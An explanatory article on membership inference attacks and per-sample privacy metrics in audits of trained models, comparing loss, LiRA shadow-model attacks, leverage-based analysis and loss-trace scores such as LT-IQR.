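# Loss and confidence scores as per-sample privacy metrics in audits of trained models

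## What a privacy audit of a trained model measures

A privacy audit tests how much someone could learn from a trained model about the individual records in its training data. Usually the auditor has one trained model and a copy of that data. Running a record through the model takes little compute and gives the record's loss, a measure of how badly the model's prediction fits it. Does sorting the records by loss show whose data is most exposed?

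Loss and confidence scores would be convenient per-sample privacy metrics because the established alternatives require the auditor to retrain the model, often hundreds of times, which is infeasible for a large model. In *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026) consider whether the vulnerability of individual training points can be assessed without that retraining. The answer depends on what it means for a point to be "exposed", and most of this research defines the term narrowly.

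### Membership, and why it can be sensitive

A training sample is one record in the data a model learns from, such as a chest X-ray labeled with its diagnosis or a row of blood-test results labeled with the outcome of a treatment. A classifier takes the input part of a sample and returns a probability for every possible label. Its confidence on that sample is the probability p that it gives to the correct label, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of p. A confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, a confidence of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a confidence of 0.01 gives 4.6. Loss and confidence can each be calculated from the other, and sorting samples by one reverses the order given by the other.

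A sample is a member if it was in the model's training data and a non-member otherwise. A membership inference attack uses the model to guess whether a sample is a member. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) brought the idea to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Genomics researchers had already studied how to detect one person's data in a pool from statistics about the pool. The attacker already has the sample but does not know whether the model was trained on it.

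Knowing that a person's data trained a model is often harmless, but not when everyone in the training data shares a sensitive trait. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. A blood test on its own does not show that someone has cancer, but the model was trained on cancer patients' tests, so membership reveals the diagnosis. In the Technical University of Munich article *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), Moritz Knolle describes a possible consequence. A former patient who gave her data to research applies years later for supplementary insurance. The insurer has learned through a third party that a tumour model used her data, so it charges her as a high-risk customer, and she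 may never find out why.

Membership inference isolates the privacy risk that a person takes on by contributing data, which is what the model reveals about participants beyond what it reveals about everyone else. If a model learns a real correlation between visible traits and a genetic disease, anyone can use it to make guesses about people with those traits, including people who never contributed data. Shokri and colleagues point out that the developer of a useful model cannot prevent this, since the model's purpose is to find patterns that hold for the whole population.

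### The loss attack

The simplest attack, the loss attack, sets one loss threshold for all samples and calls a sample a member of the training set if its loss is below that threshold. Training lowers a model's loss on the training samples, so a low loss is some evidence of membership.

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) analyzes when membership inference succeeds, framing it as a game. Someone trains a model on samples drawn at random from a population, then flips a fair coin to decide whether the attacker receives a random training sample or a fresh sample from the population. The attacker has to guess which it is. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members (training samples) that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members. The attacker's *advantage*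 is TPR minus FPR, which is zero for blind guessing and at most one.

A model overfits when its average loss on fresh samples is well above its average loss on its training samples. The difference is called the generalization gap. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and some bound B, and the attacker answers "non-member" with probability equal to the sample's loss divided by B. The average probability of that answer is then the mean fresh loss over B for fresh samples and the mean training loss over B for training samples. The attacker's advantage is the difference between these two probabilities, which is exactly the generalization gap divided by B. For example, if the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this attacker has an advantage of 0.08 against a model that labels all its training samples and 92% of fresh samples correctly.

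Neural network classifiers usually train on the logarithmic loss, which has no upper bound, so Yeom and colleagues used a threshold for them instead. The threshold is the model's average training loss, which developers often publish. With that figure, the attack needs one query to the model per sample and no training.

Overfitting is enough to make the attack work, but membership can leak without it. Yeom and colleagues constructed a training procedure that plants secret responses in a model. An attacker who holds the key can use these responses to recover membership almost perfectly, while the model generalizes nearly as well as before. An auditor therefore cannot treat a small generalization gap as proof of privacy. The theorem also concerns an average over randomly drawn samples, so it shows that losses carry information about membership overall but does not identify which samples are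 exposed.

### Why auditors look at very low false positive rates

Most attacks assign each sample a score, and the attacker chooses the threshold above which a sample is classified as a member. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but also identifies fewer members. Plotting the true positive rate (TPR) against the false positive rate (FPR) at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate members from non-members perfectly.

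For years researchers summarized membership inference attacks by AUC or by accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that both summaries are wrong for privacy. They compared two imaginary attacks, one that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else, and one that is right 50.05% of the time on any user. The two attacks have the same accuracy, but the first exposes some users with certainty while the second is of no practical use. The AUC has a similar defect because it gives weight to the whole ROC curve, including stretches where the attacker wrongly labels more than half of all non-members as members.

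Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the true-positive rate (TPR) at a fixed and very low false-positive rate (FPR), often 0.1%. Among 10,000 non-members, an FPR of 10% means 1,000 are wrongly identified as members, while an FPR of 0.1% means ten are, so the attacker can put much trust in a positive answer only at the lower rate. Against a standard image classifier, the loss attack reached an accuracy of about 60%, but its TPR was 0% at an FPR of 0.1%.

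### Shadow models and the likelihood ratio attack

The loss attack compares samples with each other. A stronger approach takes one sample and compares how confident the model would be on it if it had been in the training data with how confident the model would be if it had not. One model can't provide both confidences, but shadow models, which Shokri and colleagues introduced, can. The attacker trains these models to imitate the target and picks their training data, so the attacker knows which samples each one was trained on. Shokri and colleagues used the shadow models' outputs to train a classifier to tell members of the training data from non-members.

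The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues uses shadow models in a more targeted way. It treats membership as a statistical test between two hypotheses, that the sample was in the training data and that it was not. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test at any given false positive rate applies a threshold to the ratio of the observation's likelihoods under the two hypotheses. The full observation would be all of the model's parameters, and nobody can write down a probability distribution over those, so LiRA uses only one number, the model's confidence on the sample.

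1. Draw many random training sets from the same population as the target's data. Train half of the shadow models with the sample included and half without it.
2. Record each shadow model's confidence p on the sample and convert it to log(p/(1−p)), the logit. Raw confidences pile up near 0 and 1, and losses are lopsided too, but the logits follow a bell curve fairly closely.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the logits from the "in" models and another to those from the "out" models. This takes four numbers: a mean and a variance for each.
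4. Query the target model once, convert its confidence to a logit, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve.
5. Call the sample a member if the ratio exceeds the chosen threshold.

An attacker can reuse one set of shadow models to test every sample. For most of their datasets, Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models, with each sample in the training data of exactly half of them, and used the same 256 to test all samples. They also described an offline version that needs less compute because it trains only "out" models. It measures how surprising the target model's confidence would be for a non-member, and the attacker can train the "out" models before knowing which samples to test.

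Suppose that for one patient's X-ray the "in" logits average 5 and the "out" logits average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The target model's confidence on the X-ray is 0.99, a logit of about 4.6. The "in" curve is about 27 times as high as the "out" curve at that point, so the evidence favours membership. Another X-ray with the same confidence would have different curves and could have a ratio below one. The loss attack treats both X-rays alike because it cannot separate how hard a sample is from the effect of training on it.

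### Score, verdict and vulnerability

The X-ray now has several numbers attached to it, and audits go wrong when people swap one for another.

A confidence of 0.99, or the equivalent loss of 0.01, is a *score* that measures how well one model fits a sample.

A *verdict* is an attack's answer, "member" or "non-member", for one sample and one model. It depends on both the score and the threshold. To hold the FPR for this X-ray at 0.1%, the attacker must require a logit of at least 5.1, which corresponds to a ratio of roughly 118. The observed ratio is 27, so the verdict at that threshold is "non-member", even if the X-ray was in the training data. If the developer had retrained the model on the same data with a different random seed, the logit might have been 5.5, and the verdict would have been "member".

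*Per-sample vulnerability* is how well an attacker can tell models trained with a sample from models trained without it, over repeated training. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as two rates for a single sample x. The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that the attack calls x a member when x was not in the training data, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it does so when x was. Both probabilities are taken over the random draw of the rest of the training data and the randomness of training. They differ from rates pooled over a population of samples. For the invented X-ray, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is about 46%, so if the developer trained many models with it, the attacker would detect it in nearly half of them.

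Knolle and colleagues condense the same idea into a single figure, a separate AUC for each record. They trained 200 target models per dataset on random subsets of patients, split the models by whether a given record was in or out, and computed

AUC = Φ( (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out) ),

where μ and σ² are the means and variances of the logits in the two groups and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The result is the probability that a model trained on the record gives it a higher confidence than a model trained without it. For the X-ray it is about 0.98. None of this refers to the one model that the auditor happens to hold. Vulnerability belongs to the sample together with a training procedure and a population, and even an X-ray that the developer left out of this particular model has one.

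Differential privacy also concerns the training procedure. It bounds how much adding or removing any one sample can change the distribution of a training algorithm's output. In its basic form, the change can multiply the probability of any set of possible models by at most e^ε, where ε is a parameter. Yeom and colleagues proved, for a variant in which one sample replaces another, that no membership attack on such an algorithm can have an advantage above e^ε − 1. This limit is about 0.11 at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 1 it is above one and so excludes no attack. The guarantee holds for every sample, however unusual. It comes from the design of the algorithm, so an auditor cannot determine it from a model's losses.

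For each sample, an auditor with one model and its training data has one loss drawn from the sample's "in" distribution and none from its "out" distribution. The sample's vulnerability depends on how far apart the two distributions are relative to their spread. Sorting by loss therefore ranks samples by vulnerability only if the observed loss happens to rise or fall with that separation.

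## Why two samples with the same loss can be unequally exposed

Some samples have a low loss even on models that never trained on them. Almost any competent image classifier gives a clear photograph of a truck a loss near 0.01, whether or not it trained on that photograph. A photograph of a truck half hidden behind a tree might get a loss that low only from a model that trained on it. An auditor with only one model sees the same loss for both photographs.

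The final loss mixes two things. A sample's *difficulty* is how high its loss is under models trained without it. *Memorization* is the change in a model's behaviour on the sample that comes from having trained on it, and it usually appears as a fall in the loss. Averaged over repeated training,

loss after training on the sample = difficulty − fall in loss from memorization.

The auditor observes the left-hand side, subject to the randomness of one training run, but a membership inference attack exploits the fall in loss. One number can't determine both terms on the right. A sample may have a low loss because it is easy or because the model memorized it, and a very difficult sample may have a fairly high loss even though the model has partly memorized it.

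Carlini and colleagues observed both effects in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained 1,024 models on random subsets and plotted the losses of four images, separating the models that had trained on each image from those that had not. The images differed in how high their loss was when they were left out of training and, independently, in how low it was when they were included. An image could therefore be an outlier that the model learned almost perfectly, or a typical image that it never fitted especially well.

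These differences undermine the loss attack even on the samples with the lowest losses, where it should be most reliable. Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier on half of CIFAR-10 and took the 1% of all images with the lowest losses. Only 48% of them were members, slightly below the 50% expected by chance, so the images with the lowest losses were mostly just easy to classify. The 1% with the highest losses were all non-members, because the model had fitted its training images well. But that is little help to an auditor ranking the training data, where every sample is a member.

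### Three samples on the logit scale

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Samples A, B and C are all members of the training set. As in LiRA, each has an "in" and an "out" distribution of logits, and all six distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1.

| Sample | Confidence | Loss | "In" mean | "Out" mean | Likelihood ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
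| A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.8 | 4.5 | about 1 | 0.3% |
| B | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.5 | −1 | about 6 million | 99% |
| C | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.4 | −3 | about 330 | 62% |

A confidence of 0.99 is a logit of about 4.6. For sample A, this logit is 0.2 below the "in" mean and 0.1 above the "out" mean. The two curves have almost the same height at that point, so the observation is almost no evidence either way. For sample B, the logit is 0.1 above the "in" mean but 5.6 above the "out" mean. If both standard deviations are 1, the log of the likelihood ratio is half the difference between the squares of these two distances. For B that is about 15.6, or a likelihood ratio of about 6 million.

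The last column does not depend on the observed confidence at all. To hold the FPR at 0.1%, the attacker must put the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the "out" mean, so

TPR = Φ(μ_in − μ_out − 3.09).

Only the distance between the two means matters. It is 0.3 for A, 5.5 for B and 3.4 for C.

A and B have the same loss, but an attacker would almost never detect A and would almost always detect B. Models trained without A typically still give its correct label a probability of 99%, while models trained without B typically give its correct label only 27%. Sample C has the highest loss of the three, but the audited model's 60% confidence in its correct label is strong evidence of membership, because models trained without C typically give that label only 5%.

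Sorting by loss gives the wrong order of exposure in either direction. From most to least exposed, the samples are B, C, A. A and B have the same loss, so both sorts tie them. Sorting from the lowest loss also puts A ahead of C, and sorting from the highest puts C ahead of B.

Even the fall in loss would not rank the samples perfectly by exposure. When the mean logits are converted back to losses, training lowers the loss from about 1.31 to 0.01 on B and from about 3.05 to 0.51 on C. C's loss falls further, but B is easier to detect because detection depends on the size of the change relative to how much the model's output on that sample varies between training runs. On the logit scale, that variation is the same for both samples, and B's logit changes more.

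### Leverage and error in linear regression

The example shows what is possible, but its distributions are made up. Dorseuil and colleagues explained what makes a real sample resemble B rather than A in linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features.

Suppose a hospital uses such a model to predict the length of a patient's stay from blood values. The loss is the squared difference between the actual and predicted stay. Dorseuil and colleagues' analysis holds one patient's record fixed and treats the other n − 1 records as random draws from the population. It then derives the distribution of the loss on the fixed record when the hospital includes it in training and when the hospital leaves it out.

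Two properties of the record determine how exposed it is. The *structural error*, ε, is the difference between the patient's actual stay and the stay the true relationship predicts from the blood values. The *leverage*, h̄, measures how unusual the blood values are, regardless of the length of the stay. It is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the population, that is, the squared distance after rescaling each direction by how much the population varies along it. For normally distributed features, the average leverage equals the number of features, p. With 20 features, a record with a leverage of 5 is unusually close to the centre and one with a leverage of 50 is a clear outlier.

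An outlier has more influence on its own prediction because few other records constrain the model in its region. Including the record in training multiplies its prediction error by V/(V + h̄), where V is a random quantity that stays close to n − p. (It follows a chi-squared distribution with n − p degrees of freedom.) The two losses are therefore

"out" loss = (ε + σ√(h̄/V) · Z)²

"in" loss = "out" loss × (V/(V + h̄))²,

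where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels and Z is a standard normal variable independent of V. The term with Z is the error that noise in the other patients' records introduces into this patient's prediction. Subtracting the losses and averaging gives, to first order,

expected gap ≈ 2ε²h̄/(n − p).

A record is most exposed when its features are unusual and the true relationship predicts it badly. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the dataset grows. The gap doesn't vanish for a record with no structural error, because a smaller term, 2σ²h̄²/(n − p)², remains.

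Suppose two records both have ε² = 1, but one has a leverage of 5 and the other a leverage of 50. With n − p = 1,000 and σ² = 1, their expected training losses are about 1.00 and 0.95, and their expected gaps are about 0.01 and 0.1. The gaps differ tenfold, but the losses differ by only 5%. An auditor could not reliably detect even that 5% difference, because the training loss of the record with leverage 50 has a standard deviation of about 0.4 across draws of the other records.

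A record with a larger loss can also have a smaller gap. A third record with ε² = 4 and a leverage of 5 has an expected training loss of about 4 and a gap of about 0.04. Its loss is four times the outlier's, but its gap is less than half the outlier's.

The loss is still partly informative in this model, because the expected training loss is close to ε², one of the two factors in the gap. If all the records had the same leverage, sorting them by expected training loss would rank their exposure correctly, with the highest losses the most exposed. An auditor who assumed that a low loss meant memorization would rank them in the reverse order.

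The gap is also an average, and an attacker needs to see it through the noise. Training on the record shifts its prediction error by about εh̄/(n − p), and the error varies with a standard deviation of about σ√(h̄/(n − p)). Dividing the shift by this standard deviation gives a separation of

(|ε|/σ) · √(h̄/(n − p)).

The square of this separation is proportional to the first-order gap, so both give the same ranking. But neither of the first two records is very exposed. Their separations are about 0.07 and 0.2, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.52 and 0.56. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR is barely above 0.1% for either. When the hospital has 1,000 more records than features, a single record moves the fit very little.

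These formulas depend on the strong assumptions that the features are normally distributed, the true relationship is linear, and the label noise is normal with the same variance for everyone. They also assume that the hospital fits the model by ordinary least squares and that the attacker sees only the loss on the target record. A neural network meets none of the conditions on the model, because it learns its own features and its loss is not a simple quadratic function of its parameters. Dorseuil and colleagues apply the idea to a network's last layer, but only experiments can show whether that works.

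The two factors do appear elsewhere, which makes it less likely that they are an artefact of this setup. Wang (2017), in *Per-instance Differential Privacy*, adapted differential privacy to measure the protection of one particular person in one particular dataset. Wang found that people have stronger privacy if their leverage is small and if a model trained on everyone else predicts them accurately. One of Wang's results is for a regression method that releases a random draw from a distribution over the model's weights. *Revisiting differentially private linear regression* (2018) restates the bound, which contains the term

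√(γμ log(2/δ)) · |residual|.

Here μ is the person's leverage relative to the rest of the dataset, the residual is the prediction error of a model fitted without that person, γ controls how concentrated the random draw is, and δ is a small probability that the bound fails. Apart from the constants, this is the square root of leverage times error, the same combination as in the separation above.

### Leakage from a published average

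A record's position relative to the rest of the data can expose it even when there is no label to predict. *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?* (Azize and Basu, 2024) studies a very simple release, the average of n records with d features each. An attacker sees this average and tries to tell whether a particular record was included.

Azize and Basu define the *membership leakage* of a record as the advantage (TPR minus FPR) of the best possible attacker who targets that record. They keep the record fixed and redraw everything else, so each record has its own leakage, whereas the game of Yeom and colleagues averages over the population.

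When n and d are large, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio follows a normal distribution with variance m. Its mean is m/2 if the record was in the dataset and −m/2 if it was not. The *leakage score* m is the record's squared Mahalanobis distance from the population mean, divided by n. The best attack then has

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + √m).

This is the formula from the three-sample example, with √m replacing the distance between the "in" and "out" means. Samples A, B and C are as exposed as records with leakage scores of 0.09, about 30 and about 12.

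Azize and Basu tested the theory in simulations with 1,000 records and 5,000 yes-or-no features, and the simulated attacks closely followed the predicted curves. For the three target records they tried, with leakage scores of 3.42, 5.61 and 7.75, the formula gives a TPR of about 11%, 24% and 38% at an FPR of 0.1%, although all three would be part of the same published average. The average leakage score over the population is d/n, the number of features divided by the number of records, so releasing more features about fewer people increases exposure on average.

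If the publisher computes the average from a random half of the records, every score halves. For the record with a score of 7.75, this lowers the TPR from about 38% to 13%. Adding random noise to the average also lowers the scores. An attacker with an inaccurate copy of the record can still succeed if the copy differs from the population mean in nearly the same direction as the real record.

The regression result has a similar form. Its squared separation is (ε²/σ²) · h̄/(n − p), a squared Mahalanobis distance divided by roughly the number of records and multiplied by how badly the label fits. The result for an average lacks that last factor because there are no labels. Azize and Basu's theorem assumes independent features and describes an average rather than a trained model. They connect it to training because each step of a common differentially private method moves the parameters by a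 noisy average of the samples' gradients. (A sample's gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters would most increase its loss.) Their analysis suggests that an auditor who can see every step should insert canaries (test samples for measuring leakage) with gradients far from the rest in Mahalanobis distance.

### Is the loss all that an attacker needs?

*White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) proved that, under certain assumptions, the best possible membership inference attack uses the model only through its loss on the target sample. An attacker with *white-box* access, who can read all the model's parameters, would gain nothing over one with *black-box* access, who can only query the model and obtain the loss. This raises a serious objection to rejecting loss as a measure of exposure, since the loss may contain all the evidence about membership.

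The proof has four steps.

1. Assume that training is random and produces the parameters θ with probability proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T), where L(θ) is the total loss on the training data. The "temperature" T sets how random the training is.
2. Compare training with and without a sample z. Including z adds its loss ℓ(θ, z) to the total, which multiplies the weight of θ by exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T). The contributions of all the other samples are the same in both cases and cancel in the ratio.
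3. Probabilities must add up to one, so divide by the average of exp(−ℓ/T) over models trained without z. Write this average as exp(−τ(z)/T).
4. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then (τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z))/T.

As the theorem claims, the parameters appear in the result only through the loss, but the result also depends on τ(z). This is a kind of average of the losses that z gets from models trained without it, weighted towards the lowest ones. It measures the sample's difficulty, so the best attack compares the loss with a threshold specific to the sample. Sablayrolles and colleagues note that a low loss need not indicate membership when the sample is easy to predict. Their result reduces to the loss attack only if τ is the same for every sample.

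The thresholds for the three invented samples differ widely. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attacker should call A a member only if its loss is below 0.0005, B only if its loss is below 0.12, and C only if its loss is below 0.65. Given the losses in the table, the attacker would classify A as a non-member and B and C as members. The attacker needs only the loss from the target model, but has to get the sample's difficulty from another source.

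The theorem therefore addresses the attacker's problem, which is to infer from the loss whether the sample was a member. An auditor with the training data already knows this and instead wants to find out how well the attack would work over repeated training. In linear regression, for example, the best black-box attack on a fixed sample just applies a threshold to the loss when n − p is large, but how often it succeeds depends on the sample's leverage and structural error, together with constants that are the same for all samples.

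Sablayrolles and colleagues illustrate the role of the threshold with an average of normally distributed data, where the loss is half the squared distance between a sample and the average. Suppose the average is taken over 100 members with 2,000 features each, and every feature has a variance of 1. Including a typical sample lowers its loss by about 20. When the other members change, the sample's loss varies with a standard deviation of only about 4.5, so an attacker who knows the sample's difficulty can easily detect the fall. But losses differ between samples with a standard deviation of about 32, which makes the fall harder to detect with one threshold for all samples. In their own simulation with 2,000 features, a separate threshold for each sample distinguished members from non-members better than a single threshold.

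This is also a case where the loss works well as a privacy metric, as long as the auditor treats a higher loss as a sign of greater exposure. The samples furthest from the mean have both the highest losses and the highest leakage scores, so sorting from the highest loss gives nearly the correct ranking. Every feature has the same variance and there is no separate label error, so difficulty and exposure both depend on distance from the mean.

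On real images, Sablayrolles and colleagues found that separate thresholds made little difference. When they attacked a small neural network trained on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, a single loss threshold was right 77.1% of the time, and separate thresholds estimated from 30 shadow models were right 77.6% of the time. They suggested that the difficulty estimates were noisy, and they found that most thresholds were close to one central value.

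That result supports using the loss as evidence about an average sample, but accuracy does not show what happens to the most exposed samples. Carlini and colleagues later tested the version with separate thresholds, which adjusts for difficulty, on a CIFAR-10 model that generalized well. This attack was 56.3% accurate, compared with 59.4% for the loss attack. But at an FPR of 0.1%, where a positive verdict would be credible, it identified 1.7% of members, while the loss attack identified practically none.

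Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, also started from the result that a constant loss threshold is approximately optimal under certain assumptions. They built stronger attacks by letting the threshold depend on the model, the record or both. An attack can therefore use the loss as its signal without judging every sample on the same scale.

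### What the parameters may add

The assumption in the first step of the proof is also open to challenge. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) argue in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that it does not describe how most models are trained. Most developers use stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on a small random batch of samples. The probability formula that Sablayrolles and colleagues assumed fits a different procedure, in which the trainer adds carefully scaled random noise and shrinks the steps towards zero. Ordinary training takes a limited number of steps, which often stay large.

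Suri and colleagues used more recent results on how gradient descent behaves near a minimum of the training loss. In their analysis, the probability of ending at particular parameters depends on the loss and on its gradient and curvature around the minimum. The best membership score then adds to the sample's loss terms for the sample's *influence*, meaning how far and in which direction it pulls the parameters. One term measures the size of this pull, and another measures how well it aligns with the pull of the rest of the training data. Calculating these terms requires the model's parameters, so on this account black-box access is not enough for an optimal attack.

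The new terms resemble the factors from linear regression, where a sample's effect on the parameters is proportional to its prediction error times a vector that depends on its features and on how the other records are spread. Error and geometry matter here too, but as evidence the attacker can extract from the model.

To test the theory, Suri and colleagues built the Inverse Hessian Attack, named after the matrix that describes the curvature. The attack trains no shadow models. On Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records that a small network sorts into 100 classes, it identified 7.5% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, while LiRA identified 1.0% and the loss attack none. Results were close on two simple image datasets, where the new attack identified 0.5% and 0.9% of members and LiRA identified 0.6% on both.

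This comparison is somewhat unfair because the Inverse Hessian Attack assumes that the attacker knows every other record in the training data. Suri and colleagues therefore gave the same knowledge to a black-box attack, which trained 100 reference models for each of 1,000 target records from a smaller version of the shopping data. It reached an AUC of 0.74, while their white-box attack reached 0.79. Removing the loss from their own score lowered the AUC only from 0.791 to 0.779 and the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 19.0% to 16.7%, so most of the signal in that experiment came from the parameters.

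Suri and colleagues make a good case that the loss is not always sufficient, but their evidence has limits. The attack became much weaker when the attacker did not know the other records, so it is more useful to an auditor than to a typical outsider. The calculations take so much compute that the experiments were limited to very small models. The theory also assumes that removing one sample leaves the curvature and the minimum loss essentially unchanged. Suri and colleagues expect this to hold unless the sample is an improbable outlier, but the results on leverage suggest that such outliers are often the most exposed samples. They also leave open how much better the best white-box attack is than the best black-box one, so it is unclear how much an auditor misses by relying on the loss.

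The attacks also differed in which samples they exposed. At an FPR of about 30% on the smaller shopping dataset, LiRA and the Inverse Hessian Attack each identified about 65% of members, but their predictions matched for only 44% of them. A record that looks safe under an output-based attack may still be exposed to someone who can inspect the model's parameters.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still cites the older conclusion. It concentrates on black-box attacks partly because the optimal strategy is "primarily based on the loss function", and it argues that real attackers usually cannot see a model's parameters. However, *ImpMIA* (2025), which proposes another attack that uses the parameters, points out that many developers now publish their models' full weights. Anyone who downloads such a model can calculate gradients and curvature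 as well as losses.

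## Experiments that test single-model scores against shadow-model attacks

Researchers test a privacy score that takes little compute by running a more compute-intensive attack once and comparing the results. They train a target model, rank its training samples by the score, and then train shadow models to run LiRA, which shows which samples an attacker could detect. If the score ranks the same samples at the top, developers of similar models might be able to skip the shadow models.

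Precision and recall measure how well the rankings agree. Suppose an auditor flags the k% of training samples with the highest scores. *Precision* is the share of flagged samples that the attack also finds exposed, and *recall* is the share of all exposed samples that the auditor flagged. Flagging at random gives, on average, a precision equal to the share of exposed samples in the training data and a recall of k%. A precision of 20% is therefore ten times what random flagging would give if 2% of samples are exposed, but no better than random if 20% are. If there are more exposed samples than flags, recall stays below 100% even when every flagged sample is exposed.

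### Final loss and confidence

Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, ran this test on CIFAR-10. They trained a WideResNet28-2 image classifier on 25,000 randomly chosen images for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. It correctly labeled about 91% of test images and more than 99% of its training images. They then attacked it with LiRA, using 256 shadow models and a threshold that held the FPR at 0.1%. LiRA detected 2,435 of the 25,000 members, or 9.7%. They called these samples vulnerable, although the label records only which samples LiRA detected in one trained model and doesn't measure per-sample vulnerability.

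Ranking the members by final loss gave a precision of 21% in the top 1%. About 52 of the 250 flagged images were vulnerable, whereas random flagging would find about 24. Confidence, which Pollock and colleagues define as the margin between the model's two highest probabilities regardless of which label is correct, had a precision of 20%. In the top 5%, both scores still had a precision of 20% and found only about a tenth of the vulnerable images. The size of the gradient, with respect to either the model's parameters or the image, did no better.

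The direction of the ranking matters a great deal. Pollock and colleagues put the highest losses first. They also tested the loss attack, which puts the lowest losses first, against a slightly broader label that covered about 10.4% of members. Its precision was 11% in the top 1%, which is about chance. In the top 5%, its precision was 5%, about half of chance, so an auditor who took the lowest losses as the clearest sign of memorization would have done worse than one who flagged images at random. Pollock and colleagues don't give the direction for confidence, but they probably put the smallest margins first, because the results closely follow those of the high-loss ranking.

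A repeat of the experiment used two other networks and two other image collections, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and CINIC-10, which is larger. Flagging members at random would give a precision equal to the share of members that are vulnerable.

| Data and network | Vulnerable members | Precision of final loss, top 1% | Precision of LT-IQR, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 5.4% | 21% | 79% |
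| CIFAR-10, WideResNet28-2 | 9.7% | 21% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet40-4 | 8.6% | 11% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet28-2 | 23.9% | 27% | 97% |
| CINIC-10, WideResNet28-2 | 12.8% | 30% | 94% |

Final loss was about four times as good as chance on ResNet-20, the smallest network, and roughly twice as good as chance in the main experiment. It was barely better than chance on WideResNet40-4 and on CIFAR-100, even though its precision on CIFAR-100 was higher than in the main experiment. The last column shows a score that Pollock and colleagues designed.

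### The loss during training

LiRA needs models trained without a sample to separate the sample's difficulty from its memorization. Pollock and colleagues tried to estimate difficulty without training extra models, using the losses recorded during training. Early in training, a network has learned general patterns but memorized few individual samples, so a sample's loss at that stage roughly approximates the loss it would get from a model that never trained on it.

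Pollock and colleagues illustrate this with three CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs, all from the training set. The loss on a typical frog fell to a small value within a few epochs. A frog of an unusual colour, which they call an easy-to-fit outlier, kept a fairly high, noisy loss until about epoch 70, when the network memorized it. The loss on the third image, a hard-to-fit outlier, started high and fell during training but never came close to zero.

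The easy-to-fit outlier should be the most exposed of the three, and the typical frog the least. The easy-to-fit outlier resembles sample B in the invented example on the logit scale, the typical frog resembles sample A, and the hard-to-fit outlier resembles sample C.

To check this on more than three frog images, Pollock and colleagues took two groups of 100 members whose losses were still high at epoch 11. LiRA could identify 29% of the group whose losses later fell to nearly zero, and 12% of the group whose losses stayed fairly high. They give the average as 5%, which is lower than the 9.7% in their main experiment, so the order of the groups is more informative than the exact ratios. This result helps to explain why a high final loss is such a weak signal of vulnerability. Ranking by final loss puts the images that the network never fit at the top, while the most exposed outliers have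 final losses near zero and are ranked among thousands of typical images.

Their score, the Loss Trace Interquartile Range (LT-IQR), uses the sample's loss after every epoch:

LT-IQR = Q₀.₇₅ − Q₀.₂₅.

The loss was at or below Q₀.₇₅ in three quarters of the epochs and at or below Q₀.₂₅ in one quarter of them. The score is large only if the loss was high for at least a quarter of training and much lower for at least another quarter.

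Suppose training lasts 100 epochs. A typical image has a loss of 2 for the first 10 epochs and 0.01 from then on, so its lower and upper quartiles are both 0.01 and its LT-IQR is zero. An easy-to-fit outlier has a loss of 2 for 70 epochs and then 0.01, so its LT-IQR is 1.99. A hard-to-fit outlier has a loss of 3 for half of training and 2 for the other half, so its LT-IQR is 1. LT-IQR distinguishes the first two images even though their final losses are the same.

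In the main experiment, LT-IQR had a precision of 92% in the top 1%, so about 230 of its 250 flagged images were vulnerable. Precision fell to 76% in the top 5%, which contained 39% of all vulnerable images. The maximum possible recall with that many flags was 51%.

The exact formula seems to matter less than using the losses from every epoch. A sample's average loss over all epochs had a precision of 91%, and the slope of a line fitted to the losses had 89%. The most direct measure of memorization, the loss at an early epoch minus the final loss, had only 51%, probably because the difference between two single readings is too noisy. Because the network ended with a loss near zero on almost every member, a member's average loss mostly reflects how late the network learned it.

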